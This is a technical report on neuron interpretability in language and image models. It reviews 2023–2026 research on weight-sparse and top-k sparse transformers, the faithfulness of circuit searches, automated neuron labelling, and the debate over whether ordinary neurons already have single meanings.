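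The 60 percent also overstates how many neurons had a single meaning, because the evaluators saw only strong activations. Elhage and colleagues later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about this measure. A neuron can respond to one thing when it fires strongly and to many things when it fires weakly, so an architecture that encourages strong activations to have a single meaning may move the other meanings to the weak ones. Part of the gain didn't come from the competition, since a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm and the ordinary activation function scored about halfway between the other two.

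### Keeping one weight in a thousand

In *Weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a team at OpenAI instead limited the connections between neurons and the residual stream. A neuron needs only one connection to read a concept that occupies one entry of the residual stream, but it may need ten if the concept is spread over ten entries. Spreading a concept out therefore leaves fewer connections for other concepts.

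The team trained small transformers on Python code with cross-entropy loss. At each training step, the optimiser AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, updates all the weights. The training program then keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough to displace one of the others.

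Any weight can be nonzero at the start of training, but the number allowed to be nonzero falls steadily over the first half. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. There is also a mild limit on activations: at most a quarter of the neurons in a layer can be active at once.

To measure how tangled a model was, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right kind of quotation mark to close a string. For each task they searched for the smallest part of the model, or "circuit", that could do it. They froze every other component at its average activation and required a loss of at most 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right answer. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models, which were not forced to be sparse, with the same overall loss. Removing a circuit's few components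 from the full model badly damaged the model's performance on the task.

The circuit for closing strings has only 12 components and 9 connections. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both single and double quotes, while the other is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head later in the model uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines which closing mark the model predicts.

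This is the sum-and-difference code from the start of the report. Both neurons respond to both features if the features are "single quote" and "double quote", but each neuron represents one feature if they are "there is an opening quote" and "which kind it is". The second description is better because the attention head uses the two pieces of information for different purposes. So even in one of the cleanest known circuits, whether the neurons look mixed depends on the choice of features.

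Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text and uses the size of the average to measure depth. One component has three distinct levels, which correspond to being outside a list, inside a list and inside a list within a list. The researchers predicted from this mechanism that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. It did, and long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability.

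Only some components in the circuits had one clear meaning across all the training text. In the harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several components that also did other things. The team suggests that a small amount of superposition may be useful even when connections are scarce, or that the models may have been too narrow, with thousands of neurons where sparse autoencoders often have millions of units.

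When the researchers kept the total number of weights fixed and allowed fewer of them to be nonzero, the circuits became smaller but the predictions got worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made the circuits smaller and improved the predictions. Training for longer lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, so there was still some pressure towards tangled solutions late in training.

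### Does the model use the circuits that pruning finds?

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment on simple English stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same task loss. On the third task, only some of the sparse models did.

Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, in which the circuit had to predict "is" after a sentence opening with a man's name and "when" after one opening with a woman's name. The search found a circuit of about 30 components that did this with more than 95 percent accuracy, although there was no reason for the model to have learned the task. The corresponding real task, choosing "he" or "she", required about ten components.

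Another test used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", referring to Leo. During the search for circuits, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by picking the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The full model chose correctly 81 percent of the time when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied on that shortcut. Many of the circuits Drori found did rely on it, and they gave the right pronoun almost no probability on the same-gender prompts.

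A search of this kind can assemble a working circuit from parts that the model uses for something else. Drori set the removed components to zero rather than to their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made this problem worse. The 16-fold difference is between the smallest circuits sufficient for a task, which may not be the circuits the models use. Drori stresses that the fault lies in the search method, and that the results provide little evidence about whether training with few weights makes a model easier to understand.

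### Reading one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested weight-sparse models without searching for circuits. They set a single MLP weight to zero and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions as candidate descriptions of those places, such as "the current token is `import` or `from`".

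To test a description, the researchers restored the weight only where the description applied. A good description should recover at least 75 percent of the loss caused by removing the weight, and restoring the weight everywhere else should recover at most 25 percent. The description also couldn't apply to more than half of all tokens, which ruled out descriptions that were true nearly everywhere. The strictest test repeated this on ten samples of text that had played no part in writing the description:

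| Model | Nonzero weights that pass on the original text | Nonzero weights that pass the strictest test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense, general text | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The sparse model had less than twice as many interpretable weights as the dense one on the original text, but more than six times as many on new text. This is because most of the descriptions for the dense model had only fitted chance patterns in the original sample.

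Most nonzero weights failed the strictest test even in the sparse models, partly because the Python functions could only check nearby tokens. A weight that matters whenever a passage is about a person would fail, however clear its role. The percentages also depend heavily on which language model writes the descriptions, varying by up to about 30 points on the basic test, but the order of the four models stays the same.

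The method describes when a weight matters but not what it computes. Still, it can reveal structure inside a neuron that already has a clear label. One neuron in OpenAI's model fires mostly on numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Some of these weights matter for one-digit numbers, others for two-digit or three-digit numbers. The neuron has one recognisable meaning because its inputs are related. If they were unrelated, it would appear to have several meanings.

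### Why weight sparsity costs so much

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the researchers calls this "a terrible cost" and says the team accepts the drawback of having to train a new model in order to get clean circuits.

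Much of the inefficiency comes from hardware. AI chips have special units that multiply large, solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, these units can do about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. A sparse model's few nonzero weights are scattered irregularly, so the special units spend nearly all their time multiplying by zero. The slower general-purpose units can skip the zeros, but the OpenAI team found them faster only when fewer than 1 percent of the weights were nonzero. Even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra wiring to bring each weight to the right place, so it couldn't match the density of a chip built for solid blocks.

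Training a sparse network is also inefficient. To decide which weights to keep after a step, the training program has to work out how large every weight would become, including those that are currently zero. It therefore calculates the full gradient and then discards nearly all of it. Adam also stores running averages for every weight, and when the team kept only the most important of these averages, training got noticeably worse. Starting with a dense network and finding the largest values again at every step both add more computation.

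These causes matter when judging how hard clean neurons are to learn. When only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero and a chip multiplies by all of them, 99.9 percent of the multiplications are wasted. A sparse model could then take a thousand times as much compute as a dense one, even if it has no more nonzero weights. Anyone training such a model still needs that compute, but this doesn't mean that clean circuits need a thousand times as many working connections.

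The team doesn't expect weight-sparse models to approach the efficiency of dense ones, and it hadn't kept circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. It therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with small layers that translate activations between the two. When the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second example worked less well. The dense model seems to contain something like the sparse model's signal, but this rests on only two examples.

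### Eight active neurons out of 8,192

Limiting how many neurons can fire costs much less. The small language model that Korznikov and colleagues used for their compression experiment has five layers, a residual stream with 256 entries and 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer. Each layer calculates the activations of all its neurons, keeps the eight largest and sets the rest to zero:

$$\text{MLP}(h) = V_{\text{out}} \, \text{TopK}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}} h)\bigr), \qquad K = 8$$

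This activation function sets every value outside the top eight to exactly zero, unlike Elhage and colleagues' function, so no small values remain for a later operation to enlarge.

To score the neurons, the team gave a language model, GPT-4o-mini, texts on which a neuron fired most strongly and asked for a description. The language model then used only this description to judge whether the neuron fired in each of 20 new examples, half of which were real activations. Guessing would give an average score of 0.5. The team scored 100 random neurons from each model:

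| Model | Neurons per layer | Active at once | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | no limit | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | no limit | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | no limit | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

Making the dense model eight times wider, which gives features room for their own neurons, raised the score by only 0.06, and the confidence intervals overlap. Limiting the number of active neurons at the same width raised the score by 0.20.

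The researchers also examined 20 random neurons from the sparse model by hand and found a specific concept for each. One fires for verbs of planning, another for loud noises, and a third for the moral at the end of a story.

Individual predictions seemed to depend on few neurons. For the opening "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives the word "eat" a probability of 0.98. Switching off all but 11 neurons left that probability at 95 percent of its original value, while switching off only those 11 cut it to about a fifth. In 14 of 15 further examples, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to reach the 95 percent mark, and the typical number was 12. But this search also sets everything outside the circuit to zero, so it's open to Drori's objection. A reader commenting on Drori's post argues more generally that in a large network, one can often get the desired result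 with very few components by removing others whose effects happen to cancel.

### The price in width

Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and limits on active neurons. Let $M$ be the number of neurons per entry of the residual stream, so that $M = 32$ for the main sparse model. The loss of the finished models approximately followed

$$L = 1.70 \cdot M^{-0.038} \cdot K^{-0.015}$$

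Lowering $K$ from 64 to 8 raises the predicted loss by about 3 percent, because $8^{0.015} \approx 1.03$. To cancel this, the layer has to be wider by a factor of

$$8^{\,0.015/0.038} \approx 8^{0.4} \approx 2.3$$

The factor of 2.3 compares two sparse models. Matching a dense model takes more. The sparse model with 8,192 neurons per layer had about the same loss as the dense model with 1,024, so readable neurons required eight times the width in this setting. That is a large overhead for a company training its biggest model, but it's far smaller than the overhead of weight sparsity.

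The team hopes to reduce the penalty further by borrowing from mixture-of-experts models, which widen their MLP layers 8 to 64 times without a matching increase in computation. This may not carry over directly, because a layer has to calculate all 8,192 weighted sums to find the eight largest, and so can save computation only on the output. A mixture-of-experts router avoids calculating most of the sums, but it would have to pick the experts that contain the neurons with the largest ones.

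### Neurons that stop firing

A neuron that never makes the top eight gets no gradient, so training can't make it active again. In the main sparse model, the average neuron fires on one token in 1,024. The team called a neuron dead if it fired on fewer than one token in a million, which was true of 3.5 percent of the neurons in that model. Beyond a certain width, many of the added neurons are dead. In a model twice as wide, also limited to eight active neurons, 22.9 percent were dead, and allowing 16 active neurons lowered this only to 15.7 percent.

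These rates would probably have been higher without resampling. Every 1,000 steps, the training program gave new random weights to any neuron that had fired on fewer than five tokens in a million. At 16,384 tokens per step, that threshold is about 80 firings between checks.

Resampling lets unused neurons learn new features, but it also limits how rare a feature can be and still have its own neuron. The rule treats a perfect detector for a very rare feature the same way as a useless neuron. If a name appears on one token in a million, a neuron in this model that fires only for that name will lose its weights at the next check, however useful it is.

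The weight-sparse models also had many dead neurons. The OpenAI team tried to prevent this by leaving every neuron at least four nonzero weights. This raised the loss slightly, and the team suspects it kept some irrelevant neurons alive, which might make randomly chosen neurons look cleaner.

### What compression does to clean neurons

In Korznikov and colleagues' compression experiment, each neuron in the new, narrower layer mixed about 150 of the original neurons, while a typical original neuron had 80 percent of its activity on only about 20 of the new ones. These figures are consistent because the original layer was eight times wider, so 20 new neurons per original neuron works out to about $20 \times 8 = 160$ original neurons per new one.

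Each feature thus occupied about 2 percent of the narrow layer. This code is distributed, but much more concentrated than the theoretical fact store in which every neuron contributes to every fact. The weights of each new, mixed neuron were also roughly a blend of the weights of the clean neurons it replaced. To test this, the researchers averaged the clean neurons' weights for each new neuron, counting larger contributors more heavily. The similarity between this average and the new neuron's actual weights was 0.60, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the contributions.

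The known neurons also provided a test for sparse autoencoders. The team trained one to reconstruct the output of a sparse layer, giving it the same number of units as the layer (8,192) and letting the same number be active at once (eight). The autoencoder reproduced the outputs with a relative error of 3.8 percent, but the average similarity between a neuron's output vector and its closest match in the autoencoder was only 0.465. A network trained to predict the layer's output from its input did better, at 0.709. Evidently, several different codes can be sparse and have a low error, even when one of them is the code that produced the data.

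### Why did this work when earlier attempts failed?

Bricken and colleagues studied models whose neurons mostly fired alone and concluded that sparse activations don't produce clean neurons. Korznikov and colleagues' results contradict that conclusion if it is taken as a general rule. Nobody has tested the two designs side by side, so the reason for the difference is uncertain.

Eight active neurons can express far more than one, as pairs did in the example with 1,000 features. There are about $5 \times 10^{26}$ ways to choose eight neurons out of 8,192. If a token is a verb, belongs to a sad story and comes just before the moral, eight active neurons can represent these features separately. A single active neuron has to represent the whole combination or leave something out, and either way it will probably fire for a strange collection of texts. The OpenAI team's experiments also suggest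 that the limit can be too tight, since some activation sparsity improved the balance between loss and circuit size but too much made it worse.

Width probably matters too, since Bricken and colleagues' models may have been too narrow for clean neurons. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 neurons for every entry of the residual stream. But they scored only one sparse model for interpretability, so their results can't separate the effect of width from the effect of having eight active neurons. They have released all 35 models, and scoring the narrower ones would be an easy way to test whether width matters.

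The training text was also unusually simple. A model of children's stories needs few features for chemistry, law or French, so 8,192 neurons per layer can cover more of the features it does need. The weight-sparse models had a similar advantage because they were trained partly on Python code that OpenAI had designed to be simple and repetitive. In the one experiment here that used large general-purpose models, the gain in readable neurons shrank at the largest size.

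Finally, the two teams may have meant different things by a clean neuron. The score of 0.866 comes from examples sampled in proportion to how strongly the neuron fired, so weak activations count for less. Bricken and colleagues had come to distrust measures based on strong activations, and in the same paper examined learned features over their whole range of activation. The exact zeros in the newer model remove many weak activations, which makes hidden mixing less likely than in Elhage and colleagues' models. Scoring weak activations alone would show how much mixing remains.

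### Training against single-feature neurons

Wang, Di and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach in *Learning Towards Emergence*, training language models with a penalty meant to suppress interpretable neurons. They suspected that such neurons work like rote memorisation and hold a model back on difficult tasks.

Their method gives each activation $z$ of a neuron the score

$$\phi = \frac{(z - \bar z)^2}{S^2}$$

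where $\bar z$ is the neuron's average activation and $S^2$ is its variance. The penalty pulls the 2 percent of activations with the highest scores back towards their averages. The researchers applied it to two middle layers of three models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and trained them for a tenth of the usual number of steps. Accuracy on three question-answering tests rose by about 2 percent on average relative to ordinary training. For the largest model, answering without worked examples, the results were:

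| Test | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, hard science questions | 22.5% | 23.0% |
| PIQA, physical common sense | 67.7% | 68.0% |
| SciQ, science exam questions | 79.1% | 81.5% |
| ARC-Easy, easier science questions | 52.2% | 50.4% |

The average gain of 2 percent leaves out ARC-Easy, which Wang and colleagues report separately. Accuracy on ARC-Easy fell in five of six comparisons, and including it reduces the largest model's average gain in this table from 1.9 to about 0.6 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty helps with hard questions and hurts with easy ones. But most ARC-Challenge questions have four possible answers, and none of the models scored above the roughly 25 percent expected from guessing. The team reports no error bars, but with 1,172 questions, each ARC-Challenge score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, more than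 twice the gain in the table.

A larger problem is that the score measures how unusual an activation is, not how many features cause it. A neuron that fires strongly only for French and for cake recipes gets high scores on both. The researchers showed that neurons known to detect one feature, such as a particular language, have high scores when that feature is present, but this doesn't make a high score evidence that a neuron detects only one feature.

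The penalty applied to the outputs of whole transformer blocks, which are entries of the residual stream, not to MLP neurons. If the small gains are real, they might come from reducing the outliers that Adam tends to produce in the residual stream. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that MLP neurons with one meaning make a language model worse.

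## How interpretable are the neurons of ordinarily trained models?

The arguments for mixed neurons are meant to explain why most neurons in ordinary language models seemed to make no sense on their own. Measurements from 2023 supported this observation. In 2026, several teams using newer models and better tools found that most neurons do make sense on their own, and researchers now disagree about how much mixing there was to explain.

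### The evidence in 2023

While at OpenAI, Cammarata started a project to label neurons automatically. A language model read texts on which a neuron fired and wrote a short description. It then used only that description to guess the neuron's activation on each token of other texts, and the description scored well if the guesses followed the real activations. Bills and colleagues published the results in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023). Cammarata recalls that about 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

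In the same year, Bricken and colleagues had a rater score the neurons of their one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Bricken and colleagues concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding", and much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders.

A neuron can score low because it is mixed or because the method missed what it does. Cammarata describes a Titanic neuron that also seemed to have unrelated functions. In many of those cases, the neuron was predicting that the next word would be "boat", which the labelling tool missed because it only looked at the preceding text. The one-layer model was also a poor place to look for clean neurons, since its 512 neurons had to handle all the processing that a larger model divides among dozens of layers.

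### Small circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues asked how few neurons a model needs to make a verb agree with its subject. They gave the language model Llama 3.1 8B pairs of sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers like" and "The athletes that the managers like". The first should continue with "does" and the second with "do". They measured $m$, the model's score for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one.

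To test a circuit $C$, they left its neurons alone and fixed all the others at their average activations. They then calculated

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron fixed. If the lead is 5 points in the full model, 0 with every neuron fixed and 4 with only the circuit running, the faithfulness is 0.8. They also did the reverse, fixing the circuit and leaving the rest of the model running. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, this should remove the lead.

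About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests, counting a neuron once for each token where it mattered. The model has about 459,000 neurons in total. The circuits built from neurons were as small as those built from sparse autoencoder features.

Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they treated each entry of the MLP layer's output as a unit. That output is the sum of all the neurons' output vectors, and its entries are coordinates of the residual stream, which has no nonlinearity to single them out. Using the neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better estimate of each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap. The method replaces the nonlinear parts of the model with linear approximations that are accurate for the current input, and it needs one backward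 pass instead of ten.

A small circuit can still consist of mixed neurons. In the two-neuron code for four animals, two neurons are enough to signal a cat, but both also respond to other animals. Subject-verb agreement is also a favourable test case for finding dedicated neurons, because nearly every English sentence has a singular or plural subject, and training should favour dedicated neurons most for common features.

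In the team's second example, which is closer to factual recall, the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. Small sets of neurons represented the intermediate steps, such as going from the city to its state, and changing these neurons' activations changed the answer.

### How a neuron acquires several jobs

Cammarata goes further and argues that most single neurons have a clear meaning. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. The "one main job" often includes related side jobs. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters. When he looked more closely at strong activations in small samples of neurons, about 97 percent of the neurons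 were not arbitrary mixtures.

The 90 percent figure comes from different models, much better tools and a different standard than the 1.7 percent figure, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much neurons have changed. The 2023 project required a description to predict activations accurately, while the 90 percent is an estimate of how many poles have one main job. Cammarata warns against treating the estimate as precise, because it depends on how far down the range of activations one looks and how broadly one defines a job. He says he included a number mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one.

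He explains most of the remaining mixtures by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one feature comes to respond to a related feature, then to one related to that. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy". Later it also responded to "diy", and eventually to the full phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear side by side. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated features that happened to share it.

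The gradient of a neuron could explain this. A ReLU neuron learns only from tokens on which it already fires, and each of these moves its input weights along the token's whole residual stream vector $h$. For "diy", this vector represents the spelling and probably also home repairs and hobbies. Training on "diy" therefore raises the neuron's response to other text about home repairs, even if it is spelled differently. If the neuron comes to fire on "do it yourself" and firing there lowers the loss, training strengthens that response too.

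Such a chain can connect very different concepts, since each step only has to resemble the one before. That makes the explanation hard to refute for a neuron that has already been trained, because people who look for a link between two concepts can usually think of one. Watching the neuron during training is a better test, since the intermediate steps have to appear in the right order if the explanation is correct. Cammarata says the pattern has held wherever he has looked, but he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

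### The image model that started the debate

Cammarata also went back to InceptionV1, the image model in which he and Olah had found the cat and car neuron. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of an MIT Technology Review article, he now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

The original study also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah interpreted this as superposition, with the network storing the car feature as a pattern across those neurons so that later ones could recover it. But a re-examination found that no later neuron reads that pattern. This left a serious gap in the evidence, because storing a feature in a combination of neurons is useful only if something recovers it. The re-examination did not identify another published circuit in which later neurons recover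 a feature stored this way.

Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original network. Cammarata then trained new versions with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same, and 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Retraining the original design still produced late layers that were hard to interpret, but when he followed the least readable neurons through training, he found that they had come to respond to neighbouring concepts as well.

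If a network of the same size can have interpretable neurons, a shortage of neurons can't explain why the original ones were uninterpretable. This is consistent with the small experiments in which training missed interpretable solutions that the network had room for, and it is the best evidence that the same thing happened in a network people actually used.

Evidence from InceptionV1 is less informative about language models. InceptionV1 sorts pictures into 1,000 classes, and its last layer has 1,024 neurons, roughly one per class. A language model has far fewer neurons than things it has to name. Cammarata answers that even his smallest image models were readable, because their neurons covered broader concepts.

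The image network AlexNet gives a different result. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares its neurons with its principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The principal components reflected the network's function more completely and were easier to interpret. Principal components lie at right angles to one another, and there can't be more of them than neurons. A network in which they work better than neurons is therefore using a distributed code, but not necessarily superposition. It may resemble the two-neuron layer in which rotating the axes recovered both features exactly. AlexNet dates from 2012, so its design may have caused problems like those of InceptionV1.

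### Removing the weak activations

Tigges and colleagues tested language model neurons more systematically in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They described three ways neurons could have failed as units of analysis. Single neurons might rarely do anything identifiable, so that only groups had meaning. Each neuron might fire strongly on inputs that no short description covers, or the descriptions might be too vague to predict when a neuron fires.

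To test the first possibility, they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of expert neuron activations on each token, and the loss rose by only 2.9 percent. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

This is evidence against a code in which thousands of tiny contributions produce the answer, such as the theoretical fact store where every neuron holds a little of every fact, because removing most of the contributions from such a store would do much more damage. But a 2.9 percent rise in loss is larger than it sounds, because loss changes slowly with model size. In the formula that Korznikov and colleagues fitted to their small sparse models, halving the width of the MLP layers raises the loss by about 2.7 percent.

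The average rise in loss also doesn't show which predictions got worse. Suppose the loss is 2 nats, so that the rise is 0.058 nats per token. The probability of the right token might fall by about 6 percent in every prediction. Or it might stay the same for 99 tokens in 100 and fall from 0.9 to 0.003 for the other one. The second pattern could mean that the model has lost its rare facts, which should be stored in weak, shared activations if the theories are right. Testing the recall of rare facts after removing the weak activations would distinguish the two cases.

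To learn what the strong activations do, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons caused a neuron to fire and which later ones used its output. They then grouped the firings by these connections. Each group, or "mode", is one function of the neuron. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Others had a few, and the team says that some neurons are polysemantic. One neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for "tornado". The two words end in the same three letters, so this mode could be another that grew from a shared spelling.

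### Predicting when a neuron fires

The third possibility was that the descriptions would be too vague. Research agents (language models that can run their own experiments) described each neuron, and the team tested the descriptions in several ways.

In one test, a judge model read a description of a neuron and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text, which is a fairly easy comparison. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5 percent of the time both when the neuron fires strongly and when it doesn't. In 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly pick out 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires strongly and wrongly pick out about 5,000 others, so only about 2 percent of its picks would be right.

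In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off, then replaced its strong activations with values that a model had estimated from the description, token by token. The estimated values repaired 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could repair at best. This test is similar to the 2023 project, but it gives more weight to the activations that affect the studied model's predictions.

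The researchers also used the descriptions to write new texts, and these made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. That would be difficult without knowing what drives the neuron. But a text only needs to match one of the things the neuron responds to. If a neuron responded to French and to cake recipes, a description that mentioned only French could still pass this test.

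### Judging a neuron by what it adds

Shone and Dunlap studied each neuron's output, the vector it adds to the residual stream. They translated these vectors into words and checked whether a neuron was adding two unrelated concepts at once. This happened in about 1 percent or less of the cases they sampled.

The figure is far lower than the number of neurons that fire on several topics, because such a neuron may add the same thing each time. For example, the neuron that adds "John" does so for both a password cracker and a Gospel writer. The vector it adds is fixed, so only its inputs mix topics.

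Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' output vectors to other layers and found that the vectors keep roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This suggests that the layers mostly share coordinates, so a label for a neuron's output applies in most layers, and researchers can directly compare neurons in distant layers.

Counting neurons that add two readable concepts misses some kinds of mixing. A neuron whose output summed a thousand weak associations would have no clear reading, so it would not be counted. The count also misses a neuron that adds one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative, because it never adds both at once.

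The translation is also imperfect because it depends on the J-lens, which averages over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some of those positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. Their improved lens works mostly by discarding them. Noise in the older lens could have hidden a second concept or made one appear, so it isn't clear whether the noise would raise or lower the 1 percent figure.

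If labels describe what neurons do, people should be able to pick useful neurons by their labels. Shone and Dunlap tested this in their second study. The neurons they selected detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in models given extra training.

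These neurons were the most suitable out of hundreds of thousands, so we can infer little about a typical neuron from the results. They do rule out a code so scrambled that no single neuron is useful.

### Larger models use more neurons per token

The sparsity result of Tigges and colleagues comes from one model. A study by inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models, 17 dense and six mixture-of-experts, ranging from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9 percent.

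In every dense family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold over the same range, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The other families showed the same pattern:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
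|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Part of the increase comes from depth, since the smallest Gemma 3 model has 18 layers and the largest has 62. The number per layer still rises about six-fold, from about 780 to about 4,600.

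The dense models were also much less sparse than the model Goodfire tested. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts that the router chose, or 7.8 percent, but did not prune the "shared expert", which processes every token. inneratom-ai finds that the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under this rule when the shared expert is counted, and needs 12 percent if neurons are selected from all the experts together. The small model that Korznikov and colleagues trained to be sparse used eight of 8,192 neurons per layer, or 0.1 percent.

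None of these numbers measures whether a neuron has one meaning. A larger model may keep more neurons because it represents more details about each token, with a separate clean neuron for each. This is roughly what we would expect from Cammarata's finding that broad neurons split into specific ones as a network grows. The count matters more for whether clean neurons would make a model practical to understand. Following one prediction of the largest Gemma model completely would mean accounting for 286,000 activations, even with a perfect label for each. Following a single aspect of the prediction, such as verb agreement, may take only a few hundred.

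### Does the router do the sorting?

inneratom-ai raises a separate doubt about models with experts. Their neurons look unusually selective, meaning that the strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. But the router decides which tokens an expert's neurons receive, so it may account for some of this selectivity.

To test this, the study grouped the same tokens in two such models with k-means, a standard method for sorting vectors into clusters of similar ones. The neurons looked almost as selective on these groups as on the router's groups. So in those two models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity comes from sorting the tokens before the neurons receive them.

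It is unknown whether the same is true of Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is, and inneratom-ai hasn't yet run the comparison on it. Cammarata also reports that neurons in dense models, which have no router, are about as clean as those in models with experts. For someone trying to understand a working model, it hardly matters whether the router or the neuron sorts the tokens, because a neuron has no effect on tokens it never receives. It matters more for whether training produces single-feature neurons, since the router could be doing part of what a clean neuron would otherwise have to learn.

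### Unusual texts

The results also depend on which texts researchers use. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that a main purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so explanations that work on familiar text are of limited use. The post suggests that an explanation of a model's behaviour should tell us more than reading the prompt would. It lists inputs worth testing, including patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to get around safeguards.

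This demand is reasonable, and it is more pressing because some features are rare. If a neuron also responds to a second feature that appears on one token in ten million, a sample of a million tokens will usually miss it. The theories of sharing predict that the rarest features share neurons most, so neurons will look cleaner than they are in a modest sample of ordinary text. Tigges and colleagues searched 10 billion tokens for strong activations, which would include about a thousand appearances of such a feature. That is enough to find it if it activates the neuron strongly and somebody examines more than the few strongest activations.

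### Reactions to the "already clean" essay

Cammarata's essay attracted both enthusiasm and criticism when it appeared in October 2026. *Media Monitor* summarises the objections that MIT Technology Review collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings, and thought the essay would give the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall outlook for interpretability much.

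Cammarata accepted that some readers had taken his claims too far. He said that the news was limited and not a full solution, and that it was still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

Three weeks after Potts's objection, Tigges and colleagues published measurements that answer part of it. They tested neuron descriptions by prediction and by intervention, which provides considerably more support than a hunch. The measurements don't answer the part about difficulty, because a label for a neuron is only the beginning of an explanation.

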